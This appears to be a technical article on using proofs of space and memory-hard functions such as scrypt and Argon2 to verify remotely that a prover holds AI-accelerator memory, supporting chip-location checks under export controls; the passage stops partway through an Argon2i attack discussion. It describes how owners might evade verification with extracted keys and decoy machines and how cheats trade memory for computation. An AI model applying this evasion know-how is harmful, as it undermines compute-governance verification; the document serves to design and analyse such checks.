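# Proofs of space and memory-hard functions as tests of accelerator memory

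## What a memory test would have to show

Proofs of space and memory-hard functions are cryptographic tasks that require a large amount of computer memory. In a proof of space, a prover shows a verifier that it has set aside a given amount of storage, and the verifier can check this with little computation. A memory-hard function is much harder to compute with less memory. Cryptographers developed both to reduce the advantage of special-purpose chips, which can guess passwords or mine cryptocurrency far faster than a normal computer when the work needs little memory. Researchers have since tried related tasks on AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models. An accelerator has a large amount of very fast memory that most other machines lack. If no machine could finish a task in time without such memory, a correct and prompt answer would be evidence that the prover has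 an accelerator.

### The key and the decoy

Evidence from a memory test would be useful because the usual way of recognizing a chip remotely depends on a secret cryptographic key stored on it. To check the chip's location, a server sends it a challenge, the chip signs a reply with the key, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge must come from less than 1,500 kilometers away. Several servers together can narrow down the location, but these measurements don't locate the chip if another machine sends the replies.

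Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, argue that an owner could extract the key from an NVIDIA accelerator, ship the accelerator elsewhere and leave a decoy to answer in its place. NVIDIA did not design the key's security system to withstand an advanced physical attack, and someone with access to the chip might read the key out with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. The decoy could be any cheap computer, since signing a message takes almost no computation. Tee and Happel do not report that anyone has extracted a key from an NVIDIA accelerator, so for now the concern is about determined and well-equipped owners. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states could circumvent verification features on chips until there is substantial further research, and warn that insecure chips may need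 replacing.

Tee and Happel's own remedy is to identify the chip by its manufacturing quirks. Processing units across the chip race to increment a shared counter, in an order that differs slightly from one chip to the next. A seed from the verifier determines which threads take part and with what delays, so the owner cannot replay an old answer. On 24 NVIDIA H200 accelerators, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match of two runs did so every time. The sample is small, and nobody has yet shown that the fingerprints survive heat, transport and age, or that an adversary could not simulate them. Timing is also a problem because one run takes about 2.9 seconds, and an owner who sped it up by 1 percent would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide moving the chip about 4,300 kilometers.

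Anyone who reads a key can copy it, but nobody can copy 80 GB of fast memory that way, so a decoy would have to contain some to pass a memory test. The test could not distinguish between two accelerators of the same model. But an owner who has to leave one accelerator behind to hide the removal of another gains very little.

### High-bandwidth memory and the reference accelerator

The memory in question is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another right beside the processor. Its speed comes mostly from the number of wires connecting it to the processor. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that a single recent stack has more than a thousand, too many for an ordinary circuit board, so manufacturers mount the stack and processor on a special layer between them and the board. HBM is difficult to make and costs much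 more than ordinary server memory, but all the leading AI accelerators use it. They need its bandwidth because a language model reads all its weights from memory for every fragment of text it produces, and the processor would otherwise spend most of its time waiting for data.

Factories make HBM separately from the processor and join the two during packaging. Patel and colleagues describe buyers in China desoldering HBM from finished packages to reuse it. Finding HBM in a device is therefore stronger evidence about its class of hardware than about the particular product.

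The reference accelerator here is the SXM version of the H100, which NVIDIA lists with 80 GB of HBM at 3.35 terabytes per second (TB/s). The version has to be specified because the NVL version has 94 GB at 3.9 TB/s, and an NVIDIA datasheet lists the PCIe version with 80 GB at 2 TB/s. Newer designs have much more memory. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues gave 192 GB at 8 TB/s for NVIDIA's GB200 and a planned 1,024 GB for its Rubin Ultra.

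US export rules already define chips partly by these numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips below two ceilings. These are a total processing performance (TPP, a score for arithmetic speed) of 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" of 6,500 gigabytes per second, counting all memory attached to the chip, inside its package or out. HBM sold as a separate product has its own entry on the control list, with a threshold of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. But the threshold for data centers that came into force on November 19 uses only TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues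 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The January rule also requires exporters to have an independent US laboratory confirm the chips' bandwidth and in-package memory capacity before a shipment leaves. The laboratory has physical access to the chips, whereas a memory test would have to measure the same two figures over a network, when the chips' owner may be lying.

### Capacity, bandwidth, latency

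Capacity is how many bytes a memory holds, bandwidth is how many it delivers per second, and latency is how long one read takes. Capacity divided by bandwidth gives the scan time, the minimum time a machine needs to read its whole memory once. For the reference accelerator that is 80 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s, or about 24 milliseconds. The PCIe version of the H100 takes 40 milliseconds. The H100 NVL and the GB200 also take about 24, because their designers raised capacity and bandwidth by about the same proportion. The verifier can therefore infer little from a scan time until it has established how many bytes the prover had to read.

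A 24-millisecond scan is also short compared with network delay. Light takes 33 milliseconds to travel to a machine 5,000 kilometers away and back. A verifier at that distance would have to request many scans in a row before it could distinguish a difference in bandwidth from the network delay.

Latency matters when each read depends on the result of the last. Suppose one read takes half a microsecond and fetches 64 bytes. A prover that has to finish each read before computing the next address completes about 48,000 reads in 24 milliseconds. It fetches about 3 MB in that time, while the same chip could have streamed 80 GB. Such a task measures latency, and many cheap machines have good latency.

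### Four claims

A correct answer within the response window (the time in which the verifier accepts one) might support any of four claims:

1. The prover has the capacity.
2. The memory is fast.
3. The memory sits in one device.
4. The memory is still there later.

A memory test may have to show that the prover has enough memory, that the memory is fast, that it is all in one machine, and that it stays there. A hard disk can provide the capacity, so to show that the memory is fast, the task must force the prover to move a known number of bytes in a window too short for slower memory. Several slower machines could still pass together, because their bandwidth adds up when their reads are independent. Ten machines that each read 8 GB at 335 GB/s finish in the same 24 milliseconds as one H100 reading all 80 GB. To rule them out, the task must make the parts of the memory depend on each other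 so often that traffic between machines becomes the bottleneck. A correct answer is evidence only about the time of the test, since the owner can move the accelerator afterward, so a claim about persistence needs repeated tests at times the owner cannot predict.

### Why the data must grow from a short seed

The crudest test of capacity is to send the prover 80 GB of random data and later ask for it back. Random data does not compress, so a prover that returns it must have stored all 80 GB. But a 10-gigabit connection takes 64 seconds to carry that much data, and the reference accelerator could scan its memory some 2,700 times in that period. The transfer is too slow for the test to measure the memory's speed.

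The verifier would rather send a short seed and have the prover expand it into 80 GB. The prover can then cheat by keeping only the seed and recomputing whatever the verifier asks for. This is the time-memory tradeoff, and the test has to make recomputation too slow to be worth it. In *Proof of Space from Stacked Expanders* (2016), Ren and Devadas knew of only one family of candidates that works from a short input, which combines hash functions with graphs.

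A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length output that looks random. In proofs, cryptographers usually treat it as a random oracle, an imaginary function that returns a fresh random output for every new input and the same output when an input repeats. Under that assumption, nobody can learn an output without submitting the exact input or compress a long list of outputs. No real hash function is a random oracle. Ren and Devadas grant that the assumption is not the most satisfying in theory, but it has become standard in this line of work.

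The prover then computes a label for every node of a graph, whose arrows run in one direction and never form a loop. A node with no incoming arrows gets the hash of its number and the seed *x*. Any other node gets the hash of its number and the labels of its predecessors:

*h(v)* = *H(v, h(u₁), …, h(u_d))*

With labels of 32 bytes, filling 80 GB takes 2.5 billion nodes.

### The pebbling game

Theorists work out how much memory a graph requires by playing a game on it. A pebble on a node means the prover has that node's label in memory. The player may put a pebble on a node if it has no predecessors or if all its predecessors have pebbles, and may remove any pebble at any time. The largest number of pebbles on the graph at once represents the memory used, and the number of placements represents time, since each placement is one call to the hash function.

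An example graph has six nodes in a row, with an arrow from each node to the next and two longer arrows, from node 1 to node 5 and from node 3 to node 6. The goal is to place a pebble on node 6. The table lists the nodes that hold pebbles just after each placement.

| Placement | With four pebbles | With three pebbles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3; remove 2 | 1, 2, 3; remove 2 |
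| 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4; remove 3 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 4, 5; remove 1 and 4 | 1, 4, 5; remove 4 |
| 6 | 3, 5, 6: done | 1, 2, 5 (2 again); remove 1 |
| 7 | | 2, 3, 5 (3 again); remove 2 |
| 8 | | 3, 5, 6: done |

With three pebbles, the minimum is eight placements. When node 5 gets its pebble, nodes 1 and 4 must hold the other two, so nodes 2 and 3 have none. Node 3 depends on node 2, so both must be pebbled a second time, and using a quarter less memory therefore takes a third more hashing.

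That penalty is mild enough that a cheat would accept it. Ren and Devadas make it severe by stacking *k* layers of *n* nodes on top of a first layer, wired so that any *αn* nodes in one layer depend on at least *βn* nodes in the layer below. Suppose the player never has more than *γn* pebbles, where *γ* = *β* − 2*α*, and has to pebble *αn* bare nodes at the top. These depend on at least *βn* nodes below, of which at most *γn* already have pebbles. That leaves at least 2*αn* bare nodes, enough for two batches of *αn*, and each batch repeats the original problem one layer down. The work therefore doubles with every layer, to at least 2^*k* · *αn* placements, so twenty layers multiply it by about a million. An honest player with room for *n* pebbles needs only about *n* placements per layer, after a small rewiring that lets each layer overwrite the last.

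### What the guarantees are worth in gigabytes

In some constructions, memory and time trade off proportionally, so halving the memory doubles the time. Ren and Devadas find this unsatisfactory because someone who cuts the memory to a hundredth may be able to run the task on a special-purpose chip and gain more than a factor of a hundred in speed or energy efficiency.

Many proofs also leave a gap between the memory an honest prover uses and the memory a cheat provably needs. The erasure protocol of Karvelas and Kiayias has a gap of a factor of 32, so on the reference accelerator the verifier could be sure of only 2.5 GB out of 80. Balloon hash, a memory-hard function, has a proven gap of 8, which would secure 10 GB. Ren and Devadas recommend setting *γ* between 0.7 and 0.9, which would secure 56 to 72 GB but requires more arrows per node and thus more hashing. These figures are proven lower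 bounds. The best actual attack may need much more memory, but a verifier has no way to know that.

A function that "needs 80 GB" might need it only for a moment and use hardly any memory for the rest of its run. Several decoys could then take turns running the memory-heavy part on one accelerator. Ren and Devadas therefore count the steps at which memory use must be high, and prove that in their graphs it stays high for most of the computation.

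### Depth-robust graphs

The pebbling bounds above assume that only one or a few placements happen at a time. An accelerator can compute thousands of hashes at once, so a bound on total work offers little protection against it. Parallelism cannot shorten the time needed to compute a chain in which each hash depends on the one before it.

In a plain chain of a million nodes, a cheat can store every thousandth label, discard the rest, and quickly rebuild any missing label with at most 999 hashes. A depth-robust graph prevents this. A graph is depth-robust for given numbers *e* and *d* if removing any *e* nodes still leaves a path of *d* nodes. If the cheat stores only *e* labels, the discarded ones therefore always include a path of length *d*. To recover the label at its end, the cheat must compute every label on the path in order, however many processors are available. If *d* hashes take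 longer than the response window, the cheat will fail a challenge on that label.

A graph with an arrow from every node to every later node has this property to the fullest extent, but computing its last label would require all the other labels as input. Useful constructions get close with few arrows per node.

### How the kinds of proof relate

Ren and Devadas present the protocols as successive additions to the memory-hard function. "Transient" space is memory the prover uses once, and "persistent" space is storage it keeps.

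| Type | What it adds | Checking | Claims within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-hard function | short input, much memory | verifier repeats the work | capacity, once |
| Proof of secure erasure | hardly any slack tolerated | verifier repeats the work | capacity, once, for nearly the whole device |
| Proof of transient space | cheap checking | a few samples | capacity, once |
| Proof of persistent space | repeated audits | a few samples | capacity, now and later |

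A proof of secure erasure shows that a device has overwritten its memory with data the verifier chose, and it assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has. Any memory the proof does not cover may still hold its old contents, so a proof that misses some memory cannot show that the device was fully erased.

The verifier can check the labels with little work because the prover commits to them first. The prover hashes all the labels together in a tree and sends the verifier the hash at the root. The verifier then picks labels at random, and the prover reveals them along with their predecessors. If 1 percent of the labels are wrong, 500 random picks miss all of them less than 1 percent of the time.

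In a proof of persistent space, the prover runs a setup stage, stores the resulting data, and then answers short audits. It could delete the data and rerun the setup when an audit arrives, so the time allowed for a response must be shorter than the setup time. Proofs that a server still holds a customer's files are similar, but the customer must first upload the files, so the slow connection becomes a problem again.

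The last column of the table does not include speed or location in a single device. Ren and Devadas note that a memory-hard function may find most of its data in the processor's cache, the small, very fast memory on the chip, and so rarely read main memory. Memory-bound functions, an older family, do count the reads that miss the cache, but may need only slightly more memory than the cache holds. Designers of persistent proofs want an honest prover to answer an audit with little computation and energy, which conflicts with testing speed. An audit that reads a few kilobytes cannot show whether the other 80 GB would arrive in 24 milliseconds or an hour. Proof of Space-Time, a proposal from the same period, did require the prover to access all or most of its data at every audit. Ren and Devadas thought a function that was both memory-hard and memory-bound would resist special-purpose chips better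 than either kind alone, but in 2016 they had seen no effort to develop such a function.

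## scrypt: one long computation over a large table

*Stronger Key Derivation via Sequential Memory-Hard Functions* (Percival, 2009) introduced the term "memory-hard" and scrypt, a function that turns a password into a cryptographic key. An attacker who steals such a key can run likely passwords through the same function until one of them produces it. The usual defense was to repeat a hash function many thousands of times, which the user does once per login but the attacker must do for every guess. But a hashing circuit is tiny, so an attacker with custom chips can try many guesses in parallel. By Percival's estimates for chips made around 2002, a circuit for the common hash function SHA-256 occupied a tenth of a square millimeter and cost about one cent.

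Percival wanted every guess to use memory as well, because an attacker can't shrink memory the way he can shrink a hashing circuit. On the same estimates, 1 GiB (2^30 bytes) took up 859 square millimeters and cost $86, more than 8,000 times as much as the circuit for SHA-256. He compared scrypt at this size with PBKDF2, which only repeats a hash, and let each run for about four or five seconds on his laptop. Hardware that could find a random eight-character password within a year would cost about $920,000 against PBKDF2 and $19 billion against scrypt. Percival called these figures very approximate. He wanted to make each guess expensive, which did not require fast memory.

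### Filling the table and reading it back

The core of scrypt is an algorithm called ROMix. It takes an input block, a hash function *H* and a number *N*, and works in two phases:

1. Set *X* to the input. Then, *N* times, store *X* as the next block of a table (*V₀*, *V₁* and so on) and replace *X* with *H(X)*.
2. Then, *N* times, compute *j* = *X* mod *N*, look up *V_j*, and replace *X* with *H(X ⊕ V_j)*. The last *X* is the output.

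The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, which combines two blocks bit by bit. Each address *j* depends on the current *X*, so the machine can't compute which block to read until it finishes the previous step.

A run with *N* = 4 is short enough to do by hand. Let *H(x)* be the remainder of 5*x* + 3 after division by 23, and use ordinary addition in place of exclusive-or. (This *H* would be useless for security.) Starting from 7, the first phase fills the table with 7, 15, 9 and 2 and leaves *X* = 13. The second phase then goes as follows:

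| Read | *X* | Block to read (*X* mod 4) | Value of that block | New *X* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 1 | 15 | *H*(28) = 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 15 | *H*(20) = 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 3 | 2 | *H*(13) = 22 |
| 4 | 22 | 2 | 9 | *H*(31) = 20 |

The output is 20, after four hashes to fill the table and four to read it. The machine used block 1 twice and never used block 0, but it could not have computed that while filling the table.

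In the real scrypt, each block consists of 2*r* pieces of 64 bytes, which *H* mixes one after another with a fast function called Salsa20/8. The table therefore takes 128 × *N* × *r* bytes, as *The scrypt parameters* explains. *N* is a power of two so that the machine can find *j* by keeping the last few bits of *X*. With the common choice *r* = 8, a block is 1 KiB. Percival made the blocks this large because computers fetch small, scattered pieces of memory slowly, and he did not want this latency to dominate the running time as processors improved. Percival and Josefsson later published the specification through the Internet Engineering Task Force as *The scrypt Password-Based Key Derivation Function* (2016).

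### Storing every k-th block

Each block after the first in ROMix's table is the hash of the previous one, so a cheating machine can store only every *k*-th block and rebuild the others when it needs them. In the example, a machine that stores only blocks 0 and 2 can rebuild block 1 from block 0 and block 3 from block 2, with one hash each. It needs three extra hashes for the four reads, so the run takes 11 hashes instead of 8.

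In general, the block a read asks for lies anywhere from 0 to *k* − 1 places after a stored one, with equal probability. Rebuilding it takes (*k* − 1)/2 hashes on average. The whole computation takes *N* hashes for the first phase and *N* × (1 + (*k* − 1)/2) for the second, which adds up to *N*(*k* + 3)/2. The honest prover takes 2*N*. For a table of 64 GiB, which would fill most of the memory of an H100, the figures are:

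| Blocks stored | Memory | Hashes | Work compared with the honest prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 64 GiB | 2*N* | 1 |
| every 2nd | 32 GiB | 2.5*N* | 1.25 |
| every 5th | 12.8 GiB | 4*N* | 2 |
| every 37th | 1.7 GiB | 20*N* | 10 |

Halving the memory adds only a quarter more work. To detect this by timing, a verifier must set the response window less than 25 percent above the honest running time and must know how fast the prover can hash. If a substitute machine hashes twice as fast as the verifier assumed, it can answer on time with a fifth of the memory. Extra processors would not help it much, because it cannot start rebuilding a block until it knows the address. It would need a circuit that computes a single chain faster, and Percival's concern was that attackers would build special circuits.

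*Parallella* (Solar Designer, 2013) discusses a program that used this shortcut to mine the cryptocurrency Litecoin on a small computer board. The program kept only every sixth block, which cut the table from 128 KiB to about 22 KB and, by the formula above, multiplied the hashing by 2.25.

### Memory summed over time

Percival measured the resources needed to compute a function as memory multiplied by time. Alwen and Serbinenko later pointed out that this overstates the requirements of a function that needs much memory only briefly, since several runs can use the same memory at different times. They instead proposed cumulative memory complexity, which is the number of bits in memory summed over every step of a run, for the algorithm that gives the lowest total.

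By a quick argument, scrypt should do well on this measure. A machine that stores *p* evenly spaced blocks needs about *N*/(2*p*) steps per read. Multiplying the number of blocks by the number of steps gives *N*/2 per read for any *p*, or *N*²/2 for *N* reads. If each block has *w* bits, the total is *N*²*w*/2.

Turning this into a proof took until 2017. In that year Alwen, Chen and colleagues, in *Scrypt is Maximally Memory-Hard*, also reported that Percival's own analysis was incorrect. Their theorem treats *H* as a random oracle and allows a cheat to compute any number of hashes in parallel. Except with a very small probability, an algorithm that computes scrypt correctly has a cumulative memory cost of more than

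*N*²(*w* − 4 log *N*)/25

No function that an honest prover can compute in about *N* steps could improve on this bound by more than a constant factor, because *N* steps can fill at most *N* blocks. For *w* = 256 and *N* = 2^20, however, the proven minimum is only about one eighteenth of *N*²*w*/2.

The proof starts with a single read. Suppose a machine holds *M* bits, enough for about *p* = *M*/*w* blocks, when it receives the address *j*. Alwen and colleagues show that for at least half of all addresses, it then needs more than about *N*/(2*p*) sequential hashes. Encoding the data more cleverly than as whole blocks hardly helps, because if it did, one could use the machine to compress the outputs of a random oracle, which is impossible.

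That does not yet bound cumulative memory use, because the machine can throw away most of its memory as soon as it knows *j*. The proof therefore counts the memory the machine held before it learned *j*. If the machine reaches the right block *t* steps after learning a hard address, then *i* steps before learning it, the machine must have held at least about *N*/(2(*t* + *i*)) blocks, or it could not have reached the right block in time. Adding this up over the steps of the previous read gives about 0.35*N* when all reads take equally long. About half the addresses are hard, so the total over all reads is at least about 0.17*N*².

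The last difficulty is that this argument needs an outsider to draw each address at random, whereas scrypt gets its addresses from the hash function. Alwen and colleagues therefore start from a random hash function and change one output at a time, each time inserting a freshly drawn address. They then show that a machine behaves the same way with the final function as with each intermediate one until it has answered the corresponding read. The unpredictability of the addresses matters because a machine given all of them in advance could keep just the blocks it was about to need, which would reduce the cumulative memory complexity to the order of *N*^1.5.

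The theorem that scrypt is "maximally memory-hard" concerns the sum of memory use over all steps, which is a weaker guarantee than a memory test needs. *Sustained Space Complexity* (2017) points out that the same sum can come from a hundred times as many steps with a hundredth of the memory. Blocki and Holman (2025) note in *Data-Dependent Memory-Hard Functions* that scrypt can be computed in any space *s* from two blocks upward, in time of about *N*²/*s*. Like Ren and Devadas, they would rather count the steps at which memory use stays high, and they have designed a function, DEGSample, with a guarantee of that kind. To compute it, a cheat must either hold memory proportional to *N* for a number of steps proportional to *N*, or have a cumulative memory use that grows almost as fast as *N*^2.5.

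With a deadline, the theorem about scrypt gives a weak lower bound on memory. If the verifier allows only the 2*N* steps of an honest run, a prover must hold on average at least *N*²*w*/25 divided by 2*N*, which is 2 percent of the full table. For a 64 GiB table, that is 1.3 GiB. A cheating prover probably needs far more memory to meet that deadline, but nobody has proved it. Even the 1.3 GiB bound assumes that scrypt's real mixing step has no shortcuts, which Percival conjectured but could not prove.

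### What happened to Litecoin

Litecoin miners compute scrypt repeatedly on slightly different inputs, and a sufficiently low output earns a reward. Everyone else in the network has to check the winning output by computing scrypt once more. According to *Foundations, Properties, and Security Applications of Puzzles* (2019), Litecoin and Dogecoin use less memory to speed up verification. A 2017 OpenLDAP mailing-list message, *scrypt ASICs*, gives Litecoin's settings as *N* = 1,024 and *r* = 1, which produce a 128 KiB table. The traditional settings for passwords produce a 16 MiB table.

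A table of 128 KiB fits on a chip beside the hashing circuit. By Percival's estimates for 2002, storing it in the fast memory used for caches would take 2.6 square millimeters of chip area and cost 26 cents. Manufacturers later built such chips. MakeUseOf's *Gridseed Mini ASIC Miner Review and Giveaway* reported that an early one matched the speed of a mid-range graphics card with about a twentieth of the power. In April 2014, The Register's *It's spade sellers who REALLY make a killing in a gold rush* reported that Innosilicon's A2 chip was almost twice as fast as the best graphics card and used a fortieth of the power. The figures for the two most recent machines in the table below come from Bitmain's *L9 Product Datasheet* (2024) and a trade listing, ASIC Miner Value's *Bitmain Antminer L11 Hyd 2U (35Gh/s)*.

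| Machine | Hashes per second | Power | Energy per hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-range graphics card | about 370,000 | about 200 W | 540 microjoules |
| Gridseed unit | 360,000–380,000 | 8–10 W | 24 microjoules |
| Innosilicon A2 chip, 2014 | 1.8 million | 13 W | 7.2 microjoules |
| Antminer L9, 2024 | 17 billion | 3,570 W | 0.21 microjoules |
| Antminer L11 Hyd 2U, December 2025 | 35 billion | 5,775 W | 0.165 microjoules |

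Here a "hash" is one complete run of scrypt. An honest run writes 128 KiB and reads the same amount, so at 35 billion runs per second the newest machine would move about 9,200 TB/s, the combined memory bandwidth of about 2,700 H100s. A machine of that size could not move that much data to and from memory outside its chips, so the miners must be keeping the table on the chips, recomputing much of it, or both.

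This shows that a verifier who picks a small table ends up testing for mining chips. It is a weak argument against scrypt with larger settings, as the OpenLDAP message also says.

### One large instance or many small ones

On the reference accelerator, the obvious choice is a single instance that fills the memory. With 1 KiB blocks and *N* = 2^26, the table takes 64 GiB, or 68.7 GB out of 80. (Setting *r* to 9 would bring it to 77 GB.)

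Percival measured 3.8 seconds for a 1 GiB table on one core of a 2.5 GHz laptop processor. Work grows in proportion to *N*, so 64 GiB would take that core 64 times as long, about four minutes. Openwall, a group that develops password-security software, reports in slides that a 4 MB instance takes 16 milliseconds on a server running 24 at once, which scales to about the same time for 64 GiB. During those four minutes the machine writes 64 GiB and reads 64 GiB, 137 GB in all. Its average rate is 0.57 GB/s, less than 0.02 percent of the H100's bandwidth.

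An H100 could not run this chain at anywhere near its full memory bandwidth, and it might be no faster than an old laptop. The computation consists of 2^31 calls to Salsa20/8, each of which needs the result of the last. To move 137 GB at 3.35 TB/s, the H100 would have to finish in 41 milliseconds. That leaves 19 picoseconds per call, while a single clock cycle at 2 GHz lasts 500 picoseconds. Accelerators are fast because they do thousands of calculations at once, but these calls have to run one at a time. An ordinary server with 64 GiB of cheap memory and a fast processor core would probably finish before the H100.

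The test offers some protection against a prover that keeps the table on disk. A drive that took 100 microseconds per read would need almost two hours for the 67 million reads of the second phase. A correct answer within a few minutes is therefore fair evidence that the prover has tens of gigabytes of working memory of some kind, minus whatever it saves by recomputing blocks.

Bandwidth matters only when many instances run at once. At 0.57 GB/s each, about 5,900 instances would saturate the H100's memory bandwidth, leaving each with 13.5 MB of its 80 GB. Graphics cards mined Litecoin this way before dedicated mining chips arrived. CoinDesk (2014) reported that an overclocked Radeon R9 290X computed about a million hashes per second. If the card stored the full tables, that rate required 262 GB/s of memory traffic, more than 400 times the estimate for the single large instance. Openwall found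 that scrypt at Litecoin's table size ran about ten times faster on graphics cards than on ordinary processors, partly because a card's main memory has more bandwidth than a processor's cache.

Small instances don't depend on one another, so a prover can run them one after another in the same 13.5 MB or spread them over as many machines as it likes. A correct set of answers therefore doesn't show that it has 80 GB. Scrypt has a setting for this, *p*, the number of separate runs whose results it combines at the end. Percival recommended it as a way to add computation without adding memory. According to Openwall, scrypt is meant to make attackers pay for memory itself, not bandwidth. Cryptographers later defined bandwidth-hard functions, in which memory traffic accounts for most of the energy used. Scrypt qualifies under some simplifying assumptions, but that property concerns the energy a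 run uses, not how many bytes a machine moves per second.

To check the answer, the verifier has to repeat the whole computation, which for the large instance takes 64 GiB of its own memory and another four minutes. It can do this before it sends the challenge, but it needs a new challenge every time, because a prover can store an old answer in a few dozen bytes. Protocols built on Argon2, a later memory-hard function, let the verifier check a small sample of the blocks instead.

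## Argon2: known tradeoffs and cheaper checking

With scrypt, a prover can store half the table by doing a quarter more work, and the verifier has to repeat the whole run to check the answer. Argon2 is a newer memory-hard function in which saving memory adds much more work, and cryptographers have built protocols on it that take little computation to check. It won the Password Hashing Competition, a public contest for such functions, in July 2015. In *Argon2*, Biryukov, Dinu and Khovratovich (2015) complain that scrypt's tradeoff lets attackers build compact hardware that uses the same energy, and that users cannot set scrypt's time and memory separately.

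### Filling the memory

Argon2 first hashes the password, a random salt and all the settings into a 64-byte value. (In a memory test, the verifier's challenge would take the place of the password.) The prover expands this value into two blocks of 1 KiB each and computes every later block from two earlier ones:

*B[i]* = *G(B[i − 1], B[φ(i)])*

Here *B[i − 1]* is the block just before, and *B[φ(i)]*, the reference block, can lie almost anywhere earlier in the memory. Argon2 reads a reference block at every step, whereas scrypt fills its table as a plain chain and starts reading back from it only once the table is complete. The function *G* takes the exclusive-or of the two blocks, arranges the result as an 8 × 8 grid of 16-byte pieces, and mixes every row and then every column. Each byte of the new block depends on every byte of both input blocks, so a cheat can't start computing a block with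 only part of an old one.

A pass is one sweep through the memory. If the settings specify more than one pass, the prover goes back to the start and combines each new block with the old block at the same position.

To use several processor cores, the prover divides the memory into lanes, and each core fills one. The lanes refer to one another's blocks, unlike scrypt's separate runs, which a cheating prover can do one after another in the same small memory. Each lane has four segments, and the cores all fill the first segment of their lanes at the same time, then the second, and so on. A core may not refer to a segment that another core is still filling, so the cores only have to wait for one another four times per pass.

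Argon2 has three variants, which differ in how they choose the reference block:

- **Argon2d** takes the address from the first 64 bits of the previous block, so nobody can know it before computing that block. Half of all references go to the most recent quarter of the available blocks. The designers chose this distribution as a compromise between resisting their own best attack and spreading references evenly.
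- **Argon2i** computes addresses from the settings and a counter. This protects passwords, because an attacker on the same machine can sometimes observe which addresses a program reads. But it also means that everyone knows the addresses in advance.
- **Argon2id** works like Argon2i for the first half of the first pass and like Argon2d after that.

The challenge in a memory test is not a secret, so the verifier doesn't need Argon2i's protection.

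Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues, in *Argon2 Memory-Hard Function for Password Hashing and Proof-of-Work Applications*, also known as RFC 9106, require every implementation to support Argon2id. Their recommended settings include:

| Purpose | Variant | Memory | Lanes | Passes or running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Argon2id | 2 GiB | 4 | 1 pass |
| Default where memory is scarce | Argon2id | 64 MiB | 4 | 3 passes |
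| Logins on a back-end server | Argon2id | 4 GiB | 8 | 0.5 s on four cores |
| Disk encryption | Argon2id | 6 GiB | 4 | 3 s on two cores |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Argon2d | 250 MB | 2 | 0.1 s on one core |

The largest of these would fill only 8 percent of an H100's memory, but Argon2 allows up to 4 TiB.

### The price of storing less

The best known attack on Argon2d comes from its designers. The cheat stores every *q*-th block and records how many calls to *G* it would take to rebuild each of the others. Whenever a new block refers to one of the blocks that take the most calls to rebuild, the cheat stores the new block too, so that the number of calls doesn't compound. Rebuilding a block in scrypt means following a single chain, but in Argon2 the work branches, because a missing block may need two other missing blocks, each of which may need two more.

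The table compares the result with scrypt, using the formula for storing every *k*-th block. All values are multiples of the honest prover's. The time for Argon2d assumes that a cheating prover can compute any number of hashes in parallel.

| Memory kept | Out of 64 GiB | Argon2d, work | Argon2d, time | scrypt, work and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 GiB | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1/3 | 21.3 GiB | 4 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
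| 1/4 | 16 GiB | 20.2 | 5.5 | 1.75 |
| 1/5 | 12.8 GiB | 344 | 10.3 | 2 |
| 1/6 | 10.7 GiB | 4,660 | 17 | 2.25 |
| 1/7 | 9.1 GiB | about 262,000 | 27 | 2.5 |

The designers measure an attacker's cost as chip area multiplied by running time. Half the memory for 1.5 times as long brings the product down to 0.75, which is the saving by a factor of 1.33 that Biryukov and colleagues give in the RFC. With a quarter of the memory the product rises to about 1.4, and the attacker loses. (The 2015 specification says in one place that an attacker can go down to a quarter without loss, but its own figures only support a third.)

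The time column matters most to a verifier with a deadline. A substitute that hashes twice as fast as the verifier assumed could pass scrypt with a fifth of the memory, but would need between a third and a half of the memory to pass Argon2d. Argon2d is a real improvement, although these numbers come from the best published attack and are not a proven limit.

### Planning ahead against Argon2i

A cheat who knows all the addresses in advance also knows when it will next need each block. In the 2015 version of Argon2, later passes replaced the old blocks, so the cheat could drop a block after its last use and leave the space free until the replacement arrived. The designers responded by combining each new block with the old one using exclusive-or, which forces the prover to keep the old block. This change doesn't help when there is only one pass, and the RFC still lists an attack on Argon2i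 with one or two passes that cuts the chip cost by a factor of 5.

Joël Alwen and Jeremiah Blocki found a more general attack. Alwen and Blocki (2016), in *Towards Practical Attacks on Argon2i and Balloon Hashing*, extended it to the newer version of Argon2i. It works because Argon2i's graph is not depth-robust enough: one can remove a fairly small set of blocks and be left with only short paths. The cheat always stores that set and alternates between two phases:

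1. *Low memory.* For a long stretch, the cheat computes new blocks in order. Besides the permanent set, it keeps only the old blocks that this stretch will refer to.
2. *High memory.* Just before the next stretch, it rebuilds everything it has discarded. This takes few steps, because the paths between stored blocks are short and it can work on all of them in parallel. It then picks out the blocks it will need next and discards the rest again.

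As a made-up example, suppose a run has a million blocks, permanently storing 50,000 of them leaves no path longer than 5,000 among the rest, and each stretch covers 100,000 blocks. The cheat holds at most 150,000 blocks during a stretch. It has to rebuild nine times, and its memory use rises only during those 45,000 steps, reaching about 900,000 blocks in the last rebuild. Its cumulative memory complexity, which is memory use summed over all steps, is at most about 170 billion blocks, compared with 500 billion for the honest prover, but it computes about five and a half times as many hashes.

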